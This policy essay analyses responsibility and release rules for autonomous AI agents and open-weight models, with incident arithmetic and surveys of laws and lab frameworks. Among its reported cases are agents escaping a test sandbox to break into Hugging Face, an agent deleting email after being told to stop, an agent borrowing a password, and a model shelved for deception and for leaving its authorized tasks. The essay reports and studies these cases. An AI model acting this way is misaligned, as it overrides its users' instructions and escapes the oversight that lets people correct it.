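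Cools also said that the AI followed specific instructions, which is wrong if Wijk and colleagues are right about the prompt. But his conclusion about responsibility doesn't depend on that claim. As Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues, a company can be responsible for models that it doesn't fully control. It has less of an excuse if it had earlier warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

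This case fairly clearly leaves no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. OpenAI trained the models, wrote the instructions, removed the safeguards and restarted the tests after agents had taken over one of its own services. It therefore had enough knowledge and influence to be responsible for taking the risk, even if nobody foresaw an attack on Hugging Face. Because one company did all of this, the case is a poor guide to what should happen when the developer, the scaffold's author and the user are separate and each was only slightly careless.

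It also leaves open whether anyone committed a crime. On August 3 Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compared the incident to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the internet in 1988. A jury convicted its author, Robert Morris, under the same act, and an appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorized access, not the damage. But Morris deliberately released his program onto the internet, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents off the internet.

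The day after Schneier wrote, the Ninth Circuit ruled in Perplexity's case that only a person can "access" a computer under the act. A court applying that reasoning here could not treat the agents as the ones who accessed Hugging Face's systems. It would have to ask whether OpenAI or its staff had intended to enter them, which they probably hadn't. Under Ayres and Balkin's proposal, a court could instead ask whether the break-in was reasonably foreseeable and whether OpenAI had taken enough care to prevent it. OpenAI would have difficulty with both questions after the events of June and early July.

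## What each view implies for releasing model weights

A developer that has published a model's weights can't take the model out of use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an updated GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

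A developer decides only once whether to publish a model's weights, and has to do so before it knows how people will use them. The tool, control-shift and delegate views suggest different ways to make that decision.

### If agents are tools

If an agent only does what its user wants, the main danger in publishing it is that some users want to do harm. Most countries let almost anyone buy a kitchen knife or a laptop, and punish people who misuse them. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue for the same approach to AI. They write "Regulate harmful use, not open source development", and don't want developers of open models to be liable for what other people do with them. They quote Ben Brooks, a policy executive who has worked for companies that publish open models, comparing the tracing of a model's outputs to asking a paper company to monitor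 what its customers write. Ramaswamy and Perault write for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with money in AI companies, so they have an interest in light rules.

On this view, a developer should ask how much a release would add to what malicious people can already do, which policy writers call the marginal risk. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company tried to measure this before publishing its Inkling models. The company ran its own tests and had four outside organizations run others. It also trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, since anyone with the weights could do the same. These versions were about as good at dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking tasks as models already available to download, so the company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

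Measuring marginal risk is sensible, but a long series of releases can each pass that test and still add up to a large change. Suppose each new model raises the success rate of would-be attackers by one percentage point over the last one. Each increase looks unimportant, but after twenty releases the rate has risen by twenty points. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn about this and advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change what they release. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models.

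### If long runs take control from users

People who hold the control-shift view also worry about users who mean no harm, and some evidence supports that worry. In *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, 47.7% of 6,015 harmful runs came from the agent misunderstanding its task. Another 25.4% came from agents following instructions planted by an attacker, and 25.1% from agents complying with harmful operations. Misunderstanding was the main cause in the scenario without an attacker. These figures break down the causes of harmful runs and don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary work.

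Open weights make this kind of harm harder to correct. The developer can't see the runs, so it may never learn that its model tends to delete the wrong files. If it does, it can publish a better version, but Tse and colleagues note that the fix helps only where someone chooses to install it. They also warn that further training on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. The agent a company runs may therefore be less careful than the one the developer tested.

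The control-shift view therefore suggests testing autonomy before release. For the cloud-bill agent, that would mean giving the model long jobs with realistic permissions and checking whether it oversteps them, stops when told to and reports what it did. Thinking Machines did something similar when it had the evaluation group Apollo Research test Inkling for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. Few developers of open models seem to test thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation standards, and most met none.

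Tse and colleagues, by contrast, leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse. They say there is no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk compared with closed release, and that they will add it if such evidence appears. That is a fair reading of the evidence so far, but new evidence may be slow to appear because nobody can monitor how open models behave in use.

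### If agents are delegates

On the delegate view, an agent can do only what someone's permissions let it do. A file of weights has no permissions, so the duties should fall on whoever connects the model to accounts, files and money. Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, gives an example that supports this in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* Two developers can take the same open model and build different scaffolds around it, one for a scam-call operation and the other for a nurse-advice hotline.

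This view suggests treating weights and scaffolds separately. A government could let a model's weights circulate and still require businesses that sell scaffolds to keep logs, carry out stop commands without passing them through the model, and leave deletion off by default. If the head of the company then turned deletion on for the cloud-bill agent, they would be mainly responsible for the lost backup. Ramaswamy and Perault reach a similar rule from the tool view. They point out that four different organizations may develop an open model, run the hardware, build a service and sell the product, and they would usually hold the seller responsible.

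Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards in a scaffold, but Tse and colleagues observe that these safeguards still help to prevent accidents. An honest user has no reason to remove a check that stops the agent from deleting backups. Duties on scaffolds should reduce accidents much more than deliberate misuse, because an attacker will remove any safeguard that gets in the way.

A regulator also can't ignore the weights, because some of the danger to honest users comes from them. Mythos 5, for example, misused what it found outside its sandbox far more often than Mythos 5.2 did. A business choosing between two open models that differed this much would need to know, and it usually can't afford to run the tests itself. The delegate view therefore gives a reason to require developers to publish such test results, much as an employer asks job applicants for references.

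### Counting the incidents

A simple formula helps to show what the tool view and the control-shift view disagree about. Let *N* be the number of runs in a year and *m* the share of them that malicious users start. Let *q* be the share of malicious runs that succeed in causing a serious incident, and *r* the share of honest runs that cause one by accident. The expected number of serious incidents is then

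*N*[*mq* + (1 − *m*)*r*].

As an invented example, suppose people start 10 million agent runs a year, 0.01% of them are malicious, and a tenth of the malicious ones succeed. The 1,000 malicious runs then cause 100 serious incidents. Honest runs cause about 100 more if one in 100,000 goes seriously wrong, but only about one if the rate is one in 10 million.

With the same agent and the same attackers, accidents can cause half of the harm or about 1% of it. The two sources of harm are equal when *r* is about *mq*, here 1 in 100,000. Someone who thinks *r* is far below that will see release mostly as a question about misuse, as the tool view suggests, while someone who thinks it is higher will want tests of autonomy, and neither has to settle whether the agent is really a tool.

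Developer monitoring can lower every term except *N*. Banning accounts lowers *m*, blocking dangerous requests lowers *q*, and finding and correcting recurring faults in the model's behavior lowers *r*. Suppose monitoring prevents 90% of misuse and half of accidents.

| | Misuse | Accidents if *r* is 1 in 100,000 | Accidents if *r* is 1 in 10 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitoring | 100 | 100 | 1 |
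| With monitoring | 10 | 50 | 0.5 |

Publishing the weights moves us from the bottom row to the top one. That adds 140 incidents a year at the higher accident rate, 50 of them accidents, and about 90 at the lower rate, nearly all of them misuse. So a low accident rate doesn't justify release by itself. Defending release on the tool view also requires the claim that malicious users could do the same damage without the new model.

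Suppose 80% of the people who would misuse the model could do so with another open model that works equally well. Then the release adds only 18 misuse incidents, since the other 82 would have happened anyway. The same reasoning applies to accidents, though people who discuss marginal risk seldom mention them. If honest users switch to the new model from an older open one that was twice as accident-prone, the release makes them safer. But it may also lead people to start many more runs, because a free model makes agents cheaper to use.

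A fix can also prevent fewer accidents when the weights are public, because some users may keep running the old version. Suppose *r* starts at 1 in 100,000, and after a month the developer publishes a fix that makes accidents ten times rarer. If the model is hosted, everyone gets the fix and there are about 18 accidents in the year. If the weights are public and only half of the work moves to the fixed version, there are about 59.

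Krikorian has a good objection to counting monitoring as a benefit of closed models. A developer can cut off only its own customers, and an attacker can switch to another developer's model. In the example, if all 1,000 malicious runs moved to an open model that handled a tenth of all runs, the malicious share of that model's runs would be ten times the overall average. Monitoring would then have made the hosted models safer but left the total number of malicious runs nearly unchanged.

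### How little anyone knows about accidents

Nobody has a good estimate of *r*. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated accidents in which agents had destroyed data, and tested two commercial products, running unattended, on ten of them. In one recreation, OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both repeated the original deletion in every session. The hazard there was a placeholder file that passed the user's own check. In the other nine recreations, each product did no harm in 27 sessions.

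Twenty-seven clean sessions are compatible with a true rate of harm as high as about 10%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 runs without a serious incident. The recreations are much more dangerous than ordinary work, so they don't give a direct estimate of *r*. They suggest that *r* depends heavily on how often ordinary jobs contain the few hazards that agents reliably miss.

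Small samples are also a problem in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which looks for slight changes to harmless requests that make agents do damage. It first tries each original request five times and keeps only those that never lead to harm. But a request that leads to harm one time in ten would pass that check 59% of the time.

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four serious incidents, or about 1 in 120 million if the search caught them all. But its filter could have missed some, such as an agent deleting the wrong backup, and the transcripts came from models that a developer was monitoring.

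The formula also counts all serious incidents equally. But misuse may do more damage per incident, because an attacker can choose the target, while an agent that accidentally wrecks a company's records does so wherever it is working. If the average misuse incident does fifty times as much damage as the average accident, misuse causes more total damage even at the higher accident rate.

### Tools that are too dangerous to release

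Severity is also why calling something a tool doesn't settle whether to release it. Dynamite is a tool, and governments still license the people who buy it. Punishing misuse afterward works reasonably well when the police can find the offender, the threat of punishment deters others, and a court can compensate the victims, but it works badly for an attack that kills a great many people. Ramaswamy and Perault cite Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of publishing large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain, as an example of the hostility that open models once faced. The comparison is extreme, but nuclear weapons have no goals of their own, and that doesn't justify selling them.

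What a model can help people do matters more for its release than whether it is a tool. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries most about misuse in biology. He thinks capable models might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. A system that only answered questions could pose this danger, and it would be a tool even in Karnofsky's narrow sense. A highly autonomous agent that sorts photographs, on the other hand, could be safe to publish.

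Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering it from the training data. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defenses available, because further training can't reactivate something the model never learned. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies or that it retrieves. This is a bigger gap for an agent than for a chatbot without internet access, since the agent can search for what it lacks. Casper and colleagues add that it is unclear how well filtering can work for hacking, where the skills of attackers and defenders overlap.

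Some people accept the danger but doubt that withholding models is the right response. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, broadly agrees that advanced models could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that someone will attempt them, but she rejects strict limits on who can get the models. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* sets out their objections to emergency measures such as restrictions on what companies may release. Resilience lowers the formula's *q* for every model at once, including those that no one can withdraw. But building it takes time, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay for it.

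### Developer control and user control

The control-shift view, which is about users losing control, does not necessarily count against open weights. Publishing weights takes control from the developer and can give some of it to the user.

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24, 2026) made this point as part of its argument. The letter was prompted by the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By early August it had 235 signatories, including OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). They urged the US government not to prohibit open weights or restrict them too early. They conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard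 to trace, but said open weights give customers greater control, because customers can keep their own data, adapt the model and run it where they like without depending on one company.

Amodei, whose company didn't sign, agreed about customers' control and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He disputed the claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted mandatory tests to settle such questions for both open and closed models.

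The control the signatories describe is mostly independence from a supplier. It differs from being able to know what an agent is doing, redirect it and stop it, but it can help with all three. A company that runs the model itself knows which model it is using, can keep a complete record of each run, and can shut down the machine. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* explains that customers of hosted models can't always be sure which model they are using. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it didn't tell users that it was passing some requests to a weaker model if they appeared to be attempts to train another model on Fable's answers. After researchers complained, Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible.

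Users of hosted models can also lose access altogether. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, recalls that the US government banned Fable in June. If the head of the company built the cloud-bill job around a hosted model, someone else's decision could end it overnight.

Open weights don't give users complete control either. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out that an organization can keep using and training the version it has, but can't rebuild the model with different data unless the developer also publishes the data and methods. If the developer keeps its next model closed, the organization may be left with an aging one. Running an agent on one's own machine also doesn't ensure that it follows instructions, as Summer Yue found when hers kept deleting her email after she told it to stop.

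Open weights give malicious users more control too. Releasing them can reduce the problem that the control-shift view describes while worsening the tool view's main problem, which is misuse. Whether release does more good than harm depends on how many users are honest, how competent they are at running an agent, and how much damage the others can do.

### Closed models in the Hugging Face break-in

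The break-in is a poor argument for keeping weights closed, because the models that carried it out were closed. OpenAI had the control that closed weights give a developer but didn't use it in time. It was also testing what the models could do, as people who favor testing before release recommend. Testing a capable agent safely requires a sandbox it can't escape, and a rule that required more tests without requiring containment could make such accidents more common.

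Hugging Face found closed models unhelpful in its investigation too. Its staff first tried using hosted models to work out what had happened from the records of the attack. The records were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the records, which contained stolen passwords, stayed within the company.

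Willison thinks the incident is the best argument so far that unequal access to models is hurting people's ability to secure their software. It is a good example of user control, since Hugging Face could decide for itself what to use its model for. But a provider could also have solved the problem by giving verified investigators a less restricted version, and Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. An attacker who had downloaded GLM 5.2 would also have had the same freedom as Hugging Face.

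### How much time withholding buys

A developer that withholds its weights can't keep the capability scarce for long if others publish theirs. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first publicly available closed model to match an open model's score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

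Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones, perhaps because developers adjust their models to tests they can see. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they did not release. None of these figures measures how long open models take to match closed ones on a particular dangerous skill, or how carefully they behave when they do.

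A three-month gap weakens the case for one company to withhold its weights, but it doesn't show that withholding in general is futile. The gap is short because Moonshot and others choose to publish. If every developer at that level held back, the gap would grow for as long as they did. Amodei accordingly says that safety testing would have to be global to work. Krikorian, who doubts that Washington can control open models, notes that most companies publishing the strongest ones are outside its reach.

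A three-month delay can also help defenders. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, the successor to GLM 5.2, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. When attackers can do that, a few weeks' head start may determine whether people update their browsers in time. In the invented example, the delay alone would prevent at most 25 of the year's 100 misuse incidents. If defenders used the time to halve the attackers' success rate, there would be about 38 incidents in the remaining nine months instead of 75.

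Staged release is meant to provide such a head start. Thinking Machines describes a sequence in which a developer first gives a few users access to a hosted model, then opens it to the public with monitoring, and publishes the weights only if the evidence supports it. In an intermediate stage, customers can train the hosted model for their own purposes, but the developer can still cut them off. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers of openness instead of a yes-or-no choice. Z.AI released GLM 5.3 in stages, which Tse and colleagues, some of whom work there, cite as good practice. Vetted security firms tested the model before Z.AI published the weights. The Firefox result came later, so the stages gave defenders some warning but didn't remove the danger.

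A period of monitored use would also let developers measure *r*, because a popular hosted agent could complete 300,000 runs quickly. Thinking Machines hasn't yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move from one stage to the next, but a low measured accident rate would be a reasonable part of it. That rate would apply only to the model, scaffold and permissions the developer had observed, and someone who downloads the weights can change all three immediately.

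## How release rules and company decisions treat autonomy

Governments and companies have had to make rules for AI agents before anyone could measure how often the agents cause accidents. Some rules depend on what people use a system for, some on whether it can do something dangerous, and some on how far it can act without people. Rules about uses fit the tool view because they regulate what people do with a system, not the system itself. Rules about dangerous capabilities also fit that view if the worry is misuse. Rules about autonomy fit the control-shift view, and duties on whoever sets an agent to work fit the delegate view.

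Few rules deal with agents specifically. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and found only one government framework dedicated to agents, which Singapore released in January 2026. The papers mostly describe agents as autonomous systems that people use as tools to reach a goal, or as representatives of a principal. Much of this literature therefore treats autonomy as compatible with being a tool.

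### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act's preamble explains autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, a very low bar that a chatbot meets. A thermostat meets it too, but it falls outside the Act because it only follows a rule that people wrote. In practice, the requirement of inference excludes far more software than the mention of autonomy does.

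Most of the Act's duties depend on what a system is used for. Software that ranks job applicants is "high-risk" even if a manager makes every final decision, but the cloud-bill agent normally isn't, even if it runs all night with permission to delete backups. Autonomy matters again once a system is high-risk, because the Act requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing it must be able to halt it with a stop button or something similar. That is close to a legal right to user control, although the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules. A stop button would have helped Summer Yue when her agent was deleting her email, but the Act wouldn't have required one because sorting email isn't a high-risk use.

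The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models inside agents. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a rough proxy for capability. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, using criteria that include a model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. Developers of open models are exempt from some documentation requirements, but they lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk. They must then test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as the developer of a closed model would. The Commission can also require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though for open weights this could mean little more than removing the download page.

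The Commission's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists possible causes such as deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed. The Code also has developers consider whether a model can plan far ahead and operate autonomously, but neither ability alone counts as loss of control.

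This is a better target than autonomy, because an agent can run for a day and still stop when its user tells it to. It is less clear which people the Code means. If a model's weights are open, people who download it can still shut down their own copies when the developer can't. The Code presumably refers to a model that nobody could control. A regulator applying the idea to open weights will have to decide whether control by a competent downloader is enough.

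### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more restrictive bill in the US Congress to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill is not law and is unlikely to pass, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

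The bill would permanently ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same figure as in the EU. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

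The bill's rule on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" matters more for today's agents. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one. The table uses five of them, from Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

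| Precursor trait | Which worry it fits | Would it catch an ordinary coding agent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Control-shift | Quite possibly, since AI companies use coding agents to build AI |
| Can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers | Misuse, and agents that break out of their limits | Often, since finding a flaw is part of fixing it |
| Can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Misuse | Not because it codes, but the same model might have the knowledge |
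| Can deceive humans | Control-shift | Yes, if leaving a blocked step out of a report counts |
| Can modify its own functions | Control-shift | Perhaps, since an agent that edits files may be able to edit its own scaffold |

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, and its best evidence is the sponsors' press release. In it, the sponsors said that today's models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list.

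"Automate the process of AI research" could be read more narrowly to mean doing all of it, which would exclude current agents because they do parts of it under human direction. But the bill also covers systems that can "greatly accelerate" the process, which is harder to read narrowly. Reason cites a METR estimate, published in November, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. A court could reasonably call a doubling "great". Reason also points out that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a company unsure whether the bill covers its agent would have good reason to stop using it.

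The sponsors could accept that the bill bans some existing systems. People who think the best current models are already too dangerous would see that as the bill's purpose. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs. If he wants to keep ordinary agents legal, the phrase "could lead to" is too broad, because nearly any general skill could eventually lead to superintelligence. He has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Drafters of that bill would still have to distinguish an agent that improves AI from one that fixes bugs at an AI company.

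None of the five traits is autonomy in the sense of acting without the user's involvement. A model could help design a weapon one answer at a time, with a person reading every word. The bill therefore applies the same ban to both misuse, the concern under the tool view, and systems that escape direction, the concern under the control-shift view.

If possession were banned and a published open-weight model turned out to have one of the traits, everyone who had kept a copy would possess a banned system. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published before introducing the bill, also has the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The agency could do this at a handful of companies, but doing it for downloaded copies would be far harder. Many of the roughly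 two million open models on Hugging Face run on a laptop, as Krikorian points out, though few of them would have the traits.

### Other American approaches

A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes closer to making autonomy itself the trigger. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments. The system must also match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially be able to modify itself to get around human control. A coding agent that runs for eight hours has some of this autonomy, but that alone wouldn't make it superintelligent under the bill.

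A legislature can also tolerate a much vaguer definition of autonomy in a rule that leads to testing than in one that leads to a ban. According to its text on Congress.wiki, S. 2938 would set up a federal testing program to help Congress judge whether AI systems could "exceed human oversight or operational control". Testing a harmless agent by mistake would waste some time, while somebody may go to prison if the ban in the Sanders and Casar bill covers a harmless agent by mistake.

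California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires the larger developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Because of this threshold, ordinary coding agents don't raise the issue, and the law doesn't have to define how much autonomy is too much. The threshold also excludes almost everything that could go wrong with a company's cloud account.

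Rep. Sherman's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* concerns the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives rather than "a tool in human hands". This leaves out cases in between, such as an agent that borrows a colleague's password to finish a job. That agent is outside its user's control in one respect, but it needn't have any objective of its own.

The Stop Rogue AI Act fits the delegate view better. According to Common Dreams, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary guidelines for organizations that deploy agents. Singapore's framework also offers organizations guidance on using agents, which it describes as usually having "some degree of independent planning and action taking" toward a user's goal. Every coding agent on the market fits that description. Such a broad description isn't a problem here, because advice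 about logs and permissions is as useful for harmless agents as for dangerous ones.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed restricting Chinese open-weight models because of who made them, regardless of the models' uses, capabilities or autonomy. Their report treats American companies' adoption of these models as a security risk. According to The Record, which covers cybersecurity, they recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead. Their proposal would bar a Chinese model that only summarizes documents for a federal contractor, but not an American one that runs unsupervised for days.

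The chairs' worry makes the most sense on the delegate view. A firm might refuse to let a competitor's former employee handle its secrets, however closely it supervised the work, because the employee may still be loyal to someone else. Similarly, a developer could in principle train a model to serve the developer's own interests or those of its government. But a rule based on nationality doesn't protect against an American model that misreads its instructions, and the chairs' remedy could put more such models into use.

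### Defining autonomy in a rule

Legislators who want autonomy to trigger a rule could measure it by the length of a run or the size of the job, but a fixed threshold would soon be out of date. If the length of tasks that models can finish keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, the best models will reach a threshold of ten times today's best in about a year (3.6 × log₂10 ≈ 12 months). Ordinary coding agents would reach it some months later. A fixed threshold might still suit a rule that triggers extra testing, but a ban would gradually extend to products that nobody had meant to prohibit.

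Another possible dividing line is whether a person approves each action. This is easy to check, but the user can change the setting in a second. It also covers the wrong cases, since many experienced users of coding agents automatically approve every action when they are just writing software.

A rule could instead depend on what an agent can do without approval. It might apply when an agent can take irreversible actions that affect people other than its user, such as emailing customers, deleting their records or moving their money. A coding agent in a sealed copy of a project would be exempt even if it ran for a week. The cloud-bill agent would be covered as soon as someone let it delete customer backups. This rule would match the danger fairly well, and an inspector could look up the permissions it depends on. But somebody has to decide which actions are irreversible, and an agent can sometimes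 get access that nobody gave it.

That last problem needs a separate test of whether the model respects limits, which is closer to the Code of Practice's idea of loss of control. Together, the two tests would exempt most ordinary coding work. But the first test is about how someone has set up an agent, and only the second is about a model that a developer might release. So I doubt that a release rule should treat "autonomy" as a single property with a single threshold.

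### Thresholds in company frameworks

AI companies have moved in a similar direction. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as one of four categories of risk. The April 2025 version replaced that category with AI self-improvement and moved "long-range autonomy" to a list of research topics that did not trigger safeguards on their own. OpenAI has since tightened its safety requirements.

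Anthropic's October 2024 policy set a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching it would lead to more testing rather than a ban. That was wise, because agents can now finish some week-long jobs, and a threshold that sounded demanding in 2024 would now describe an ordinary product.

Newer thresholds depend more on what autonomy makes possible. In 2025 Google DeepMind described a level at which a model understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that the company can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic considers systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for autonomous work and subterfuge. Reliance and access depend on how people deploy a model, so Anthropic can't assess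 this risk from the model alone. It can find out how its own staff use the model, but a developer that publishes a model's weights will have little idea who relies on the model or for what.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro

OpenAI and Moonshot each limited a model in the autumn of 2026, for different reasons. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

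This decision fits the control-shift view, since an agent that leaves its authorized task takes a decision away from its user, even if the user is honest and the task is harmless. It also fits the delegate view, as an employer might turn down a talented applicant who ignored instructions during a trial week. OpenAI judged how the model behaved when it had some autonomy, so it didn't have to define how much was too much. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

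Moonshot limited what Kimi K3.1 Pro could do by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data, and published the weights in November. According to The Next Web, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its failure rate doubled, but it still scored about two and a half times as high as its predecessor, which got 33%. An attacker who upgraded from the old model would still gain a great deal.

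Moonshot's choice fits the tool view because it makes the model somewhat less useful to criminals without changing its autonomy. Someone could still run the cloud-bill job on Kimi K3.1 Pro, and there is no reason to expect the filtering to make the model more careful with backups.

The two companies' release plans partly explain the difference. Moonshot planned to publish its weights, and filtering survives further training better than a habit of staying within a task does. Moonshot could also have tested for oversteps, and the results would have helped honest users. But a limit on capability was one of the few limits on malicious users that Moonshot could expect to last, and even that limit was modest.

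### When someone else adds the scaffold

Both kinds of test become less informative when other people choose the scaffold, which is the software around a model. Krikorian says that this software determines what the model can "access, remember, and act on". An evaluator who only asks the model questions without a scaffold learns what it knows but little about what it would do over a thousand steps.

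Evaluators therefore have to put the weights in some scaffold, and what they can conclude depends on what they are measuring. A capability test shows the minimum a model can do. If the model breaks into 60% of the test systems with the best scaffold the evaluators tried, someone may later build a scaffold that gets it into 80%. Developers can allow for this by adding a safety margin or by trying hard to get the highest score they can.

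Testing whether a model stays within its limits in one scaffold doesn't establish a minimum for how well it will do so in others, because a different scaffold can make it behave better or worse. For example, OpenAI's product scaffold and instructions made its models over 100 times less prone to the attacks seen in the Hugging Face break-in. Suppose a regulator allows one serious overstep in 1,000 runs. A model that oversteps once in 100 runs in a research scaffold would fail. With a 100-fold reduction in a commercial scaffold, the same model would overstep once in 10,000 runs and pass.

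The Code of Practice has developers test models with scaffolds and tools similar to those expected in use. This works fairly well for a hosted model whose developer also sells the agent. An open model has no single expected use, so its developer would have to try several scaffolds, including one with wide permissions and no reminders of the rules. Businesses could use the worst result to estimate how much they would be relying on the scaffold to keep the agent within its limits.

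Someone still has to test the model and scaffold together, as people run them, and European law leaves a gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Building a scaffold requires no training, so a business could turn a published model into an agent that works unsupervised for days without taking on those duties. If the use isn't high-risk, the business would also have few duties for the agent as a system. A rule that made sellers of scaffolds test their agents for oversteps would close most of this gap. It would not cover people who build a scaffold for their own use, as the head of a small company could now do by asking a coding agent to write one.
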